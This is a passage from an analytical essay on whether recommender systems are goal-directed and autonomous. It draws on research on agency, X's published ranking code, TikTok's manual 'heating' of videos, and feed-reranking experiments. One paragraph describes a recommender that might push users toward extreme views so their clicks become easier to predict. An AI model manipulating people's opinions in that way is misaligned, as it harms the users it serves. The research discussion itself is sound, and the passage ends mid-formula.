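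The system does not have to identify every viewer correctly. Showing everyone the wrong video would give a rate of (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15, so a system that identifies viewers correctly with probability *q* has a rate of 0.55*q* + 0.15(1 − *q*). This is higher than the 0.35 from random choice whenever *q* is more than a half. The definition sets no minimum margin, so a system that was right 51% of the time would still qualify with a rate of 0.354, although it would need about 57,000 viewers before its lead over random choice reached two standard errors.

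With other numbers, a system can beat random choice while ignoring its viewers. If video A were more appealing, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, always showing A would get 0.45 and random choice only 0.40. This system would still not be goal-directed, but only because it would fail the test of autonomy, which requires its choices to depend on its environment.

The result also depends on which videos the random choice is made from. Suppose the original site adds 998 videos that each have a 1% chance of a click. A random choice from the whole catalogue now gets a click about 1.1% of the time, so always showing A does more than thirty times better. Likewise, once a real recommender has selected its candidates, almost any choice among them may beat a random choice from the catalogue. Anyone who claims that a recommender does better than random therefore has to say which set of videos the random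 choice is made from.

They also need to know how viewers react to videos the site does not normally show them. If the site always matches videos to viewers, someone would have to show randomly selected videos to some viewers to find out.

### How a recommender learns to match videos to viewers

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, describe a cycle through which software can improve. The software offers the user something, such as a video. The user then chooses what to do, which reveals something about their preferences and determines how well the software's choice turned out. The software learns from the result and makes another offer.

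In their model, the software is in a situation *s* and chooses an action *a*, which leads to a new situation *s*′ with probability *P*(*s*′ | *a*, *s*). If *U*(*a*, *s*′) is the value of that result, the expected utility of the action is

EU(*a*, *s*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *a*, *s*) × *U*(*a*, *s*′)

where the sum covers every possible *s*′. The software picks the action with the highest total. For the two-video site, *s* is the type of viewer and *s*′ is whether the viewer clicks. If a click is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, showing A to a cook has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and showing B has 0.2.

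A new site would have to estimate these probabilities. It could show each video to 100 cooks and 100 chess players. The cooks would click about 60 times on the first video and 20 times on the second, and the chess players about 10 and 50 times. The site could then match videos to viewers. The trial would produce about 80 fewer clicks than correct matching from the start, because the 400 viewers would click at a rate of 0.35 instead of 0.55. Engineers often use *bandit algorithms*, which balance trying new options against using the best one found so far. While a system is still learning, it may do no better than choosing at random.

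According to Burr and colleagues, the designer chooses the utility function and keeps it fixed, while the software can learn its model of the world from experience. They do not expect the software to work through every possible outcome, since a rule of thumb can be just as effective.

However, Burr and colleagues treat the user as part of the software's environment, whereas Cristianini and colleagues count users as parts of the system. This affects what the goal can be. On the first view, a click is an effect the software has on its environment. But if users are part of the system, a click happens inside it, and the goal of the whole system would then have to be an effect outside it, such as revenue from advertisers.

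Viewers can also change, and Burr and colleagues warn that long exposure to some kinds of content may alter their beliefs and desires. If steady exposure to cooking videos turned every chess player into a cook, the site's click rate would rise from 0.55 to 0.60. Software that aimed only for the next click might cause this change by accident, but the change would serve the software's goal if that goal were to get the most clicks over several months.

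### The objection that everything has a goal

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 if the system does exactly what it does and 0 otherwise. A site that always shows video A maximises the number of times A appears on the screen, and does twice as well as random choice. Even a list of videos produced by a random-number generator maximises a function that rewards that exact list. If such functions count as goals, calling an autonomous system goal-directed adds nothing. Cristianini and colleagues require only that the system does better than random at "some outcome", which does not exclude these cases.

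One response is to ask whether a goal gives the better explanation of what a system does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two descriptions of the same behaviour. An *agent* picks the best action for some goal, apart from occasional mistakes, while a *device* follows a rule that links inputs directly to outputs. They start by treating the two as equally likely, and then calculate

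*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*ₐ / (*M*ₐ + *M*_d)

Here *M*ₐ is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all candidate goals, and *M*_d is the same average over all candidate rules. Each candidate has a weight, which can halve with every extra bit needed to describe it. A goal that just lists everything the system did would need a very long description, so it would get almost no weight.

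Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the minimum of 36. It counted as a device when it ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall. A simple rule explained the wall-avoiding path better than a desire to avoid walls did. The test does not require a system to plan ahead. Orseau and colleagues mention a network from the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The network only reacts to the current position, and describing its calculations would take a huge list of numbers, but it is easy to say that it tries to win.

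The two-video site is too small for this test to be very useful. Suppose a device is equally likely to follow any of the four possible rules (A or B for each type of viewer), while an agent is equally likely to seek as many clicks as possible or as few. A device then has a 1 in 4 chance of matching the videos to the viewers, and an agent has a 1 in 2 chance. Perfect matching therefore makes "agent" only twice as likely as "device", however long it continues. With ten types of viewer, there would be 1,024 rules and the odds would be 512 to 1.

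To apply the test to a real recommender, researchers would need a record of its inputs and outputs, but not its code. They would also need lists of plausible goals and rules, and a model of how viewers respond, so that they could work out what each goal would require. Their answer could depend on which goals and rules they listed.

### What happens when the consequences change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) criticises this approach for looking only at what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it does not block the pipe for a reason. The paper proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm that sets prices to make a profit would change them if its customers became more sensitive to price.

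On the two-video site, the test would be to swap the viewers' tastes, so that cooks prefer B and chess players prefer A. A fixed matching rule would keep showing A to cooks and its click rate would fall, while a system that retrained on the new clicks would soon switch. Kenton and colleagues accept that their test excludes most trained models once training has stopped, although it includes the training process that produced them. It also excludes the thermostat, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on when the room was cold. A thermostat together with its designers would be an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for a cooler.

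This test also rules out the made-up goals. A site that shows A regardless of the consequences does not adapt to anything, so it is not an agent, even though it is good at showing A.

Kenton and colleagues can also distinguish a goal from a means to it. Suppose a recommender adapts to changes in what people click on, and clicks usually lead to viewing time. Researchers could stop clicks from affecting how long people watch. If the recommender then stopped adapting to changes in clicks, they were only a means, but if it kept adapting, they were a goal in themselves.

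Kenton and colleagues give the example of a recommender that might push people towards extreme views because this makes their clicks easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the person's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing them. Kenton and colleagues reply that engineers usually build such models from past clicks, which already reflect how recommendations changed people. If people had reacted differently, the data would have been different, and so would the model and the recommendations. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the system may therefore still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

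For a real recommender, researchers would have to know how its selections would change if viewers reacted differently. This would require experiments, or at least a suitable natural change in viewers' tastes. Researchers would also have to wait for retraining and check that engineers had not made the adjustment themselves. If they had, the agent is the software together with the engineers, just as the goal of accurate labels sometimes belongs to the crowdsourcing platform together with its customer.

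### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single decision, they predict that the system will choose action *d* in situation *s* with a probability π_β(*d* | *s*) proportional to

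exp(β × EU(*d*, *s*))

The number β represents how closely the system's choices follow the goal. If β is 0, every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. With *n* possible actions, the score is

MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)]

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". "Maximum entropy" means that the predictions assume as little as possible beyond how well the system does at the goal. The score is in bits when the logarithms are base 2.

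If the goal is clicks, perfect matching on the two-video site scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. Always showing A scores 0, because any positive β predicts this choice better for cooks but worse for chess players. A system that identifies 80% of viewers correctly scores 0.28 bits. In the version where video A was more appealing, so that always showing it beat random choice, doing so scores only about 0.04 bits.

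Showing everyone the wrong video also scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues explain that a system that reliably gets the worst result is unlikely to do so by accident, though they suggest one could give such systems a negative score.

The table compares the rules for the original two-video site. In the last column, "adapts" means the system changes its choices after the viewers' tastes swap.

| Rule | Click rate | MEG for clicks | Adapts |
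|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.35 | 0 bits | No |
| Always A | 0.35 | 0 bits | No |
| Fixed matching | 0.55 | 1 bit | No |
| Matching with retraining | 0.55 | 1 bit | Yes |
| Wrong video for everyone | 0.15 | 1 bit | No |

Under Cristianini and colleagues' definition, both kinds of matching would be goal-directed. The last rule probably would be too, since it does better than random at avoiding clicks. Only Kenton and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of matching, and that distinction matters most when tastes change.

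MacDermott and colleagues accept that the objection about made-up goals would defeat their measure if goals could be about the system's own actions. A system that always shows A would score a full bit if the goal were for A to appear. They avoid this by measuring only goals about other variables, such as clicks. This restriction is reasonable for recommenders, since a company usually cares which video appears only because of what happens next.

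They also tested the measure on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. The score fell as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. For the same reason, a high click rate is weak evidence that a recommender is pursuing clicks if viewers would have clicked on nearly anything.

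The method can search a class of possible goals when nobody knows which one a system is pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a recommender suspected of trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. But observational data alone is not enough, because the researchers need to run different policies and measure the results. The search may also take too much computation for a large system, and it will miss any goal involving something the researchers did not think to measure.

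### Choosing a frame for a recommender

All three tests support Abel and colleagues' claim that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame. Orseau and colleagues have to choose the lists of goals and rules, and MacDermott and colleagues have to choose which variables the goal may concern. Kenton and colleagues say explicitly that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the model includes. For example, if a recommender pursued viewing time but researchers recorded only clicks, clicks would look like its goal.

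Under Abel and colleagues' claim, researchers need no further facts about the recommender, but they do have to report whether they counted its viewers and its retraining as part of the system, which outcome they measured, and which random choice they compared it with. Two researchers can then disagree about whether the same recommender is goal-directed without either being mistaken, if one studied a frozen model and the other studied a year of retraining.

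The right frame depends on the question. To find out whether the software can keep up with changing tastes without help, researchers have to include the retraining and leave out the engineers. They have to include the people who can change the training objective if they want to know whether the company will keep pursuing viewing time.

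## Who chooses what a deployed recommender shows

Besides setting a recommender's objective, a company's staff decide which posts are allowed in, give some accounts an advantage, sell places in the feed and sometimes pick an item by hand. The case for calling a recommender autonomous has so far relied on the assumption that staff set only the objective and leave the selections to the software.

The social network X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest service to examine because it has published much of its ranking code. It released the first version on 31 March 2023 and a major update in September 2025. In January 2026 it published a rewritten system, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised new releases every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X updated that code on 15 May.

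In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the 2025 version, which runs to about 615,000 lines. They traced each part of the finished feed back to the code and data that produced it, and set aside any code that the current pipeline never reaches. Without that last step, an auditor could easily mistake leftover files from 2023 for part of the current system. Those files refer to 36 settings that no longer exist, including some for filtering out posts from "competitor" accounts. The findings concern only the published code. X may run it with different settings, and outsiders cannot confirm that X runs this code at all.

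### Which posts can appear

When a user opens X's "For You" feed, the 2025 system collects about 1,700 candidate posts. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts more than 48 hours old. Engineers wrote these limits into the code. Whoever chose 48 hours had no particular post in mind, but the rule keeps almost everything ever posted on X from reaching the ranking model.

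Other filters require judgement. Four remove posts that Grok, X's language model, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Someone at X decided to remove spam, but Grok decides which posts are spam, and the published code does not define the term. The instruction "show video 7 to anyone who would enjoy it" similarly specifies the video but leaves the system to judge who would enjoy it. The Grok filters are off by default in the published code, so X may not use them.

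The company also chooses where the candidates come from, and the software then finds the posts. The 2025 code can draw on about 35 sources of posts from accounts the user does not follow, and X's settings determine which of them run and how many posts each supplies. The newer code has two main sources, according to the description X (2026) published with it. One fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows, and the other searches the rest of X for posts that match what the user has liked or replied to before.

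One of the 2025 routes is harder to classify. X keeps an internal table of "evergreen" posts, which can reach users by extra routes, and Bekavac and Mayer could not find out how a post gets into it. The table is one more piece of software if a program fills it by a general rule, but it is closer to a list of instructions if an employee adds posts one at a time. The table may make little difference, since the evergreen routes added in 2025 are off by default.

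### Predictions and weights

Ranking takes two steps. A model first predicts how likely the user is to do various things with each post. The 2026 list has 15 of them, including liking the post, replying, lingering over it ("dwell"), blocking its author and reporting it. The system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ *w*ᵢ × *P*(actionᵢ)

The predictions are the best evidence for autonomy. X claims to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", which leaves the model to learn what is relevant from the user's own history. Social Media Today reported Musk's claim that the algorithm had been "purely AI" since November. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discussed the 2023 release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. He wrote that two models trained on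 the same data by different methods will generally behave more alike than two trained on different data by the same method. If so, the behaviour of X's users affects the predictions more than the engineers' choice of method does.

Somebody has to set the weights, such as how many likes a reply is worth, and nothing in X's description suggests that the model learns them. According to a blog post that Bekavac and Mayer cite, a reply in 2023 was worth 27 likes, or 150 if the person who posted the original engaged with it.

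Suppose Ana has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 0.2% chance of replying to it, while for post B the chances are 4% and 1%. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 27, A scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.002 = 0.154 and B scores 0.04 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.31, so B ranks first. The scores would be equal if a reply had a weight of 7.5. If an engineer cut the weight to 5, A would rank first, by 0.11 to 0.09. The same edit would reorder posts for everyone else on X, even if the engineer had never seen any of those posts.

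Narayanan explained that Twitter stored the weights separately from the code because it needed to adjust them often. Twitter had already changed the published file once by the time he wrote. The 2025 version has 30 weights, all set to zero. Every weighted sum would then be zero, so X must supply the real weights when the system runs. The 2026 description gives the formula and mentions that blocking, muting and reporting count against a post, but it doesn't give the values of the weights.

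The company also decides what the model predicts. Narayanan observed that in 2023 Twitter did not appear to predict whether users would dwell on a post. He approved, because rewarding dwelling would favour posts that people cannot help staring at. By 2026 dwelling was among the predicted actions. Users' behaviour may have taught the model who dwells on what, but the company added dwelling to the formula.

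### Boosts and demotions

Further rules adjust the score. In the 2025 code, a post from an account the user does not follow keeps 75% of its score by default, and so does a reply. A reply from such an account therefore keeps about 56% (0.75 × 0.75).

The 2023 code contained a much larger adjustment. It multiplied the scores of posts from accounts that paid for a subscription by four for users who followed them and by two for everyone else. Narayanan warned in his Knight First Amendment Institute article that this does not mean two or four times as many people saw the posts. Doubling a post's score from 0.1 to 0.2 moves it past fifty posts if they all score between those values, but does not change its rank if every post above it scores more than 0.5. The company knew which accounts it was favouring, but it would have needed an experiment to find out how many more people saw their posts as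 a result.

By 2025 these multipliers had disappeared or sat in code that no longer ran. However, the ranking model still received information about whether an author had paid. It might have learned from users' behaviour that posts from paying accounts attract more replies, and so ranked them higher, or it might have learned the opposite. Both versions could therefore give paying accounts the same advantage, but the company chose its size only in the first.

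Demotions are harder to study because the published code contains labels such as "DoNotAmplify" but not the conditions that trigger them. Narayanan noted that Twitter had withheld even the training code for most of its models that detect rule-breaking posts, for fear that people would use the code to evade detection.

A boost for one named person would be closer to an instruction than a boost for everyone who pays. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* mentions that critics have accused Musk of raising his own reach on X, but it offers no figures or proof. It adds that many conservative users believed the previous management was restricting their reach. The multipliers that Bekavac and Mayer describe apply to whole classes of accounts or posts, so they do not settle either complaint.

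### Advertisements and promotion by hand

Some items in the feed bypass the ranking. The 2025 code inserts material from about twenty other modules, such as advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow, at positions that engineers fixed in advance. In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, the developer Mehmet Aras reports a similar arrangement in the May 2026 release. According to Aras, the code also places a "push-to-home" post at the top whenever the request for the feed specifies one, which is as direct an instruction as "show video 7". The name suggests that this happens when someone opens X from a notification, in which case whatever selected the notification also chose the post.

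An advertiser outside the company chooses a particular item and pays for it to appear. X's software then chooses where it goes and apparently helps determine who sees it, since Aras found that the advertising component receives each user's country, language and device. Paying gets the advertisement shown openly and with the company's help, without the fake viewing records that the spammers in the earlier example needed.

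TikTok's staff could choose individual videos to promote, a practice called "heating" that Forbes' *TikTok’s Secret ‘Heating’ Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (20 January 2023) made public. Staff entered the number of views they wanted a video to get, and the system made sure it got them, according to The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral*. They often used this to court influencers and brands. Forbes had spoken to six current and former employees and obtained internal documents. According to one document, quoted in Deseret News' *TikTok employees can control what goes viral through heating button*, heated videos accounted for "around 1-2%" of all daily video views.

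A TikTok spokesperson gave a much lower figure, saying that only a few people could approve videos for promotion in the United States and that such videos made up about 0.002% of those in users' feeds, according to TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral*. Both figures can be right if the document's is a share of views and TikTok's is a share of different videos, in which case a heated video got 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average one. But if TikTok counted every appearance of a video in a feed, the two figures contradict each other by the same factor. They may also cover different countries, since TikTok's was for the United States.

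In heating, an employee chooses the video and the number of views, and the software finds the viewers. If Ana saw a heated video, TikTok was pushing it because an employee had chosen it, and it reached her because the software picked her as a viewer.

### What users can decide

Some user controls are absolute. Before ranking anything, X removes posts that contain words a user has muted or come from accounts the user has blocked, so the company's ranking weights cannot bring them back. Clicking "not interested" has a weaker effect. It can lead the model to predict the same reaction to similar posts, but X decides how much that prediction affects their ranking. Narayanan found that negative feedback had a high weight in 2023, which made giving it worth a user's time.

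Users can also avoid the ranking. In 2023, X's "Following" tab listed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The user's choice of accounts therefore determined which posts appeared, though the recommender may have influenced that choice.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this from an experiment with 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers assigned each user a feed at random and paid them to use it for about seven weeks.

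Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic one followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. This comparison covers only 556 people, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from half a percentage point to seven. Those who switched also gave answers about policy and current events that were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. Someone who turns the recommender off may therefore keep seeing accounts that it originally chose for them and that they now follow by choice.

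### Experiments that change the ranking rule

If a company can change what people see by rewriting a rule, the feed should follow the rule closely. Researchers have tested this without the platforms' help, using browser extensions that intercept the platform's selected posts and reorder them before the user sees them.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X with 1,256 people for ten days, using the first three days as a baseline. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. During the baseline, flagged posts made up about a tenth of what people saw. In one experiment, the extension then pushed flagged posts far down the feed, which cut the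 number people saw by 91.2% compared with a control group. In a parallel experiment, it added flagged posts, which raised exposure by 23.1%.

People's attitudes changed much less than their feeds did. On a scale from 0 to 100, feelings towards the other party became 2.11 degrees warmer in the first experiment and 2.48 degrees colder in the second. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals that almost reach zero. Afterwards, 74.2% of participants reported noticing no effect of the extension on their experience of X.

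Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X, for six months around the 2024 American election. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. The first moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, the second did the same and also moved down toxic posts, and the third inserted news from 95 credible sources. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of the two parties, and the fifth replaced them with ones likely to interest supporters of both.

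Together, the five alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations, which is very little. They reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, but the alternatives had no detectable effect on their well-being or their knowledge of the news.

The 91.2% result is the most informative about who chooses. The research team wrote a rule and a language model applied it, so nobody on the team had to go through the feeds deciding which posts to hide. Within a week, most posts of one kind had gone. A company could do at least as much with its own recommender, since it can also change the candidates and the weights.

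The experiments do not show what would happen if a company kept such a rule in place. X's model selected posts as before, and the extension then overrode its selections. If the change were permanent, the model would retrain on how people reacted, and users might start writing different posts. Stray and colleagues expect the effect on hostility to be larger in that case, partly for this reason.

### Picking one post and changing the rules for all

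People do not make most of the individual selections, which is a strong argument that the recommender is autonomous. Even by the higher figure in TikTok's document, 98% of views were of videos that no employee had heated. Selecting by hand on that scale would be impossible, since an employee who spent one second on each of X's 1,700 candidates would need 28 minutes to fill one user's feed.

A deployed recommender's own processes determine the great majority of its selections. The argument for calling it heteronomous is that operators can override any selection and retune the whole system whenever they like. But being able to choose an item is different from choosing it, just as a landlord who could override a thermostat but never has is not choosing the temperature.

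A defender of heteronomy can argue that staff approve of the totals they leave alone, since they watch them and would step in if they disliked them. Staff can easily know how many replies people write in total, and if they look at that number and leave the weight for replies as it is, they have made a decision about it. But the argument doesn't extend to single posts. Nobody at X knows that Ana saw a particular reply this evening, so nobody can have approved of it.

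Retuning also affects more selections than overriding does. When an employee heats a video, the rest of the feed follows the usual process, but after an engineer changes a weight, every later selection depends on that change, even though the engineer chose none of them.

### One selection, one week and one year

For a single selection, the recommender usually counts as autonomous. Its weights are already set when Ana opens her feed. If her history were different, she would see different posts. No employee's decision that evening affects what she sees, unless it is an advertisement or something staff have promoted.

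A longer period gives staff more chances to intervene. Suppose 1% of TikTok views are of heated videos, spread evenly among viewers. Someone who watches 100 videos has a 63% chance of seeing at least one heated video (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and after 700 videos the chance is 99.9%. Almost every regular user would see a video an employee had picked. But 99% of their viewing would be of videos nobody had picked, however long they used the app, so manual promotion at this rate would never make the feed as a whole heteronomous.

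Engineers can change what a recommender shows by changing its rules. In March 2023, Musk said that Twitter's algorithm would be updated every 24 to 48 hours. Suppose an argument breaks out on Monday and replies soar, and on Wednesday engineers reduce the weight for replies. On Thursday the recommender is still selecting every post, but the engineers are responsible for the calmer feed, just as a Mechanical Turk customer who reposts a failed job is responsible for the better labels. If the engineers change nothing and the argument fades because people lose interest, the system has settled down by itself.

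Over a year or more, the company's decisions explain many of the largest changes. Between 2023 and 2026, X dropped the multipliers for paying accounts, connected Grok's labels to its filters, added dwelling to its predictions and published a new ranking system built around a different kind of model. Users' habits also changed, and the models will have adjusted to them, but engineers had written the multipliers into the code, so a change in habits could not have removed them.

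These verdicts are compatible, because a recommender can be autonomous in choosing tonight's posts while its operator controls how the feed changes from year to year. But Cristianini and colleagues also claim that no other system controls such a machine, "including its designer", which is hard to maintain for X over any period that includes a change of weights.

### What outsiders cannot check

Determining who chooses what a particular service shows would require dated records of every change to its weights and rules, and of every item that staff promoted or demoted by hand. X's published code contains neither. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where the 2025 system depends on something that X did not release.

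| Part of X's 2025 system | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Age limit | The rule and the number of hours | Nothing |
| Sources of candidates | Names of the sources | Which ones run, and how much each supplies |
| Predictions | The kinds of reaction predicted | The models |
| Weights | How the system combines them | Their values |
| Grok filters | What happens to a labelled post | How Grok decides on a label |
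| Evergreen posts | That a list exists | Who or what fills it |

The May 2026 release includes a small trained model that people can run. It demonstrates the calculation, but X describes it as a "mini" version, so it may not rank posts as the full one does. Aras found that 16 files in the release rely on a missing module, and that the code that assembles the feed will not compile without it.

Published code also goes out of date. By the time of the audit, the repository that X opened in 2023 had received only two substantive updates, in July 2023 and September 2025, although Musk had spoken of changes every day or two. Some of the code would have been useful for checking what the system does. According to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, Twitter removed a part that measured how often it served tweets from particular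 groups of users soon after the first release. The 2025 version can count how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts each user receives, but this logging is off by default, and outsiders cannot see whether X has turned it on.

Experiments can make up for some of this. With a browser extension, researchers can record what a feed contains and how people react when it changes, but they can observe only the posts that the platform has already chosen. When Piccardi and colleagues wanted to add flagged posts, they had to take them from other participants' feeds. Stray and colleagues could not alter what people saw on their phones. Testing a feature inside the platform generally requires the company's cooperation, which companies rarely give, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The European Commission fined X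 €120 million in December 2025, partly for failing to give researchers the data access that European law requires.

Manual promotion is the hardest part to detect from outside the company, because a heated video looks like any other video in the feed. Deseret News noted that, according to Forbes, TikTok had never publicly disclosed the practice. The estimate of 1–2% came from an internal document, and without that document an outside researcher would have had no reason to doubt that software had picked every video.

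## Which goal a deployed recommender pursues

Even a complete record of who picked each video would not show which goal a recommender pursues. Cristianini and colleagues describe that goal in two ways in their 2021 article. In the body, they write that a recommender pursues "an externally set goal", perhaps more traffic and advertising revenue. In the conclusion, they write that social machines pursue goals "not necessarily set by their designers".

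The word "necessarily" allows both statements to be true, since designers might set the goals of some machines and not others. But Cristianini and colleagues also say that such agents are best explained by goals their designers did not intend. They call these emergent goals of the whole system, which may drift as different people join. Recommenders are their main example, so they most likely use "goal" in more than one sense. The word could have at least four senses here.

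| Candidate | Example for a video site | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's aim | Profit from advertising | Managers' plans and decisions |
| The training objective | Expected viewing time | The code and its settings |
| The goal that best fits the behaviour | Viewing time, or perhaps just long videos | Experiments on what the system selects |
| The net effect on users | More viewing and less sleep | Comparison with people who used a different system |

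The objective a company gives its recommender can differ from what the company wants. In 2012, YouTube changed its recommender's objective from views to viewing time. It would have had no reason to do so if it had wanted views for their own sake.

Cristianini and colleagues do not distinguish the company's aim from the training objective, so their "externally set goal" could be either. Their "emergent" goal is closer to the net effect of the system's choices, because they also define an autonomous agent's purpose that way.

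### The purpose of a system is what it does

This definition comes from Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who applied cybernetics to organisations. Beer wrote in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) that "the purpose of a system is what it does", and he repeated the principle in a lecture in Spain, published as *What is cybernetics?* (Beer, 2002). He thought there was no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. *A System Is Designed to Do Exactly What It Does, Or* (Jose, 2022) quotes Beer as writing that a good observer will "impute the purpose of the system from its actions".

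One of Beer's examples was a car company that moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that his car developed new faults before the garage had fixed the old ones. The company may have seen this as a way to keep less money tied up in parts, but Beer saw a system for not supplying them. He admitted that such examples might be absurd, but thought they supported his view that purposes come from observers. If purposes do come from observers, his principle does not give a recommender one true goal either, because an advertiser and a viewer may describe what it does differently.

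The usual objection is that the principle turns side effects and failures into purposes. In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (the initials of Beer's slogan), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that New York's buses both carry passengers and emit carbon dioxide, but only carrying passengers is their purpose. He also argues that knowing an organisation's purpose can help predict its actions even when it fails to achieve that purpose. Iran's intelligence service has often failed to keep Israeli agents out, but someone who assumes it is trying to can still predict, usually correctly, that it will question security staff and intercept messages.

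The best reply is that if a system keeps missing its stated purpose and nobody corrects it when they could, the people in charge may care more about something else it does well. Alexander agrees that this is worth considering, but objects that the slogan makes it sound like the only explanation, when the task may just be hard.

Aashish Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, defends the principle as an often useful rule of thumb. In a comment that Alexander quotes, Reddy limits it to bad results that come from a system's incentives rather than from the difficulty of its task. For example, a civil service that rewards caution will be slow even if its leaders praise innovation.

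Recommenders fit Reddy's version fairly well, because engineers can watch the results and change the weights. If YouTube had known for years that its suggestions rewarded videos people soon abandoned, and had done nothing, it would have been hard to believe that the company wanted satisfied viewers. However, such inaction would be evidence about the company's aim, and people can accept an effect without aiming at it, as a bus company accepts exhaust fumes because it wants to move passengers.

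The net effect is a poor guide to the software's own goal, because a recommender has too many effects. One that lengthens viewing also uses more electricity than random suggestions would, since phones and servers run for longer. Electricity use would then be a purpose of the recommender by Beer's principle. It would also count as a goal under Cristianini and colleagues' definition, which requires only that the recommender do better than random at producing an outcome.

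We can separate a recommender's goals from its side effects by asking how its behavior would change if the world changed, as in Kenton and colleagues' test for agents. If engineers halved the electricity needed for each minute of video, a recommender trained on viewing time would not look for other ways to use the saved electricity. If viewers began to abandon cooking videos after a few seconds, it would learn to show them something else.

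### Telling clicks from viewing time

We can tell from a system's behaviour which of two goals it pursues only when the goals favour different choices. Suppose that on the invented site with two videos and two types of viewer, video A lasts 2 minutes, video B lasts 10, and everyone who clicks watches to the end. The expected viewing time is then the chance of a click multiplied by the video's length.

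| | Chance of a click on A | Chance of a click on B | Expected minutes from A | Expected minutes from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Chess players | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 5.0 |

A system that maximises clicks shows item A to cooks and item B to chess players, while one that maximises viewing time shows B to everyone. An observer could therefore tell which goal the system pursues from what it shows cooks, but not from what it shows chess players, who see B either way.

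If both videos lasted 5 minutes, expected viewing time in minutes would be five times the chance of a click. The two goals would then favour the same video for every viewer, and watching the system could not show which goal it pursues. For cooks, the goals favour different videos only if B is more than three times as long as A, because A is three times as likely to get a click. For chess players, A would have to be more than five times as long as B.

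Checking whether a system does better than random choice doesn't reliably separate these goals either. Random choice produces 2.1 minutes of viewing per visit on average. The system that maximises clicks produces 3.1, even though it shows cooks the wrong video for maximising viewing time. The system that maximises viewing time shows everyone B, which produces 3.5 minutes but gets clicks from only 35% of visitors, the same as random choice. By this measure, the system that maximises viewing time appears to pursue only that goal, but the one that maximises clicks appears to pursue both.

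A system that shows B to everyone also looks as if it ignores its viewers. Researchers could test whether it does by cutting B to 5 minutes. If cooks still clicked on it 20% of the time, they would watch it for an average of 1.0 minute, less than the 1.2 minutes for A. A system that maximised viewing time would switch cooks to A once it had learned this, while a system that followed a fixed rule of showing B would keep showing it to them.

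Real recommenders usually combine several measures, which makes the inference harder. Suppose a system gives each click a value of *c* and each minute a value of *w*. With the original lengths, it shows A to cooks if

0.6*c* + 1.2*w* > 0.2*c* + 2.0*w*

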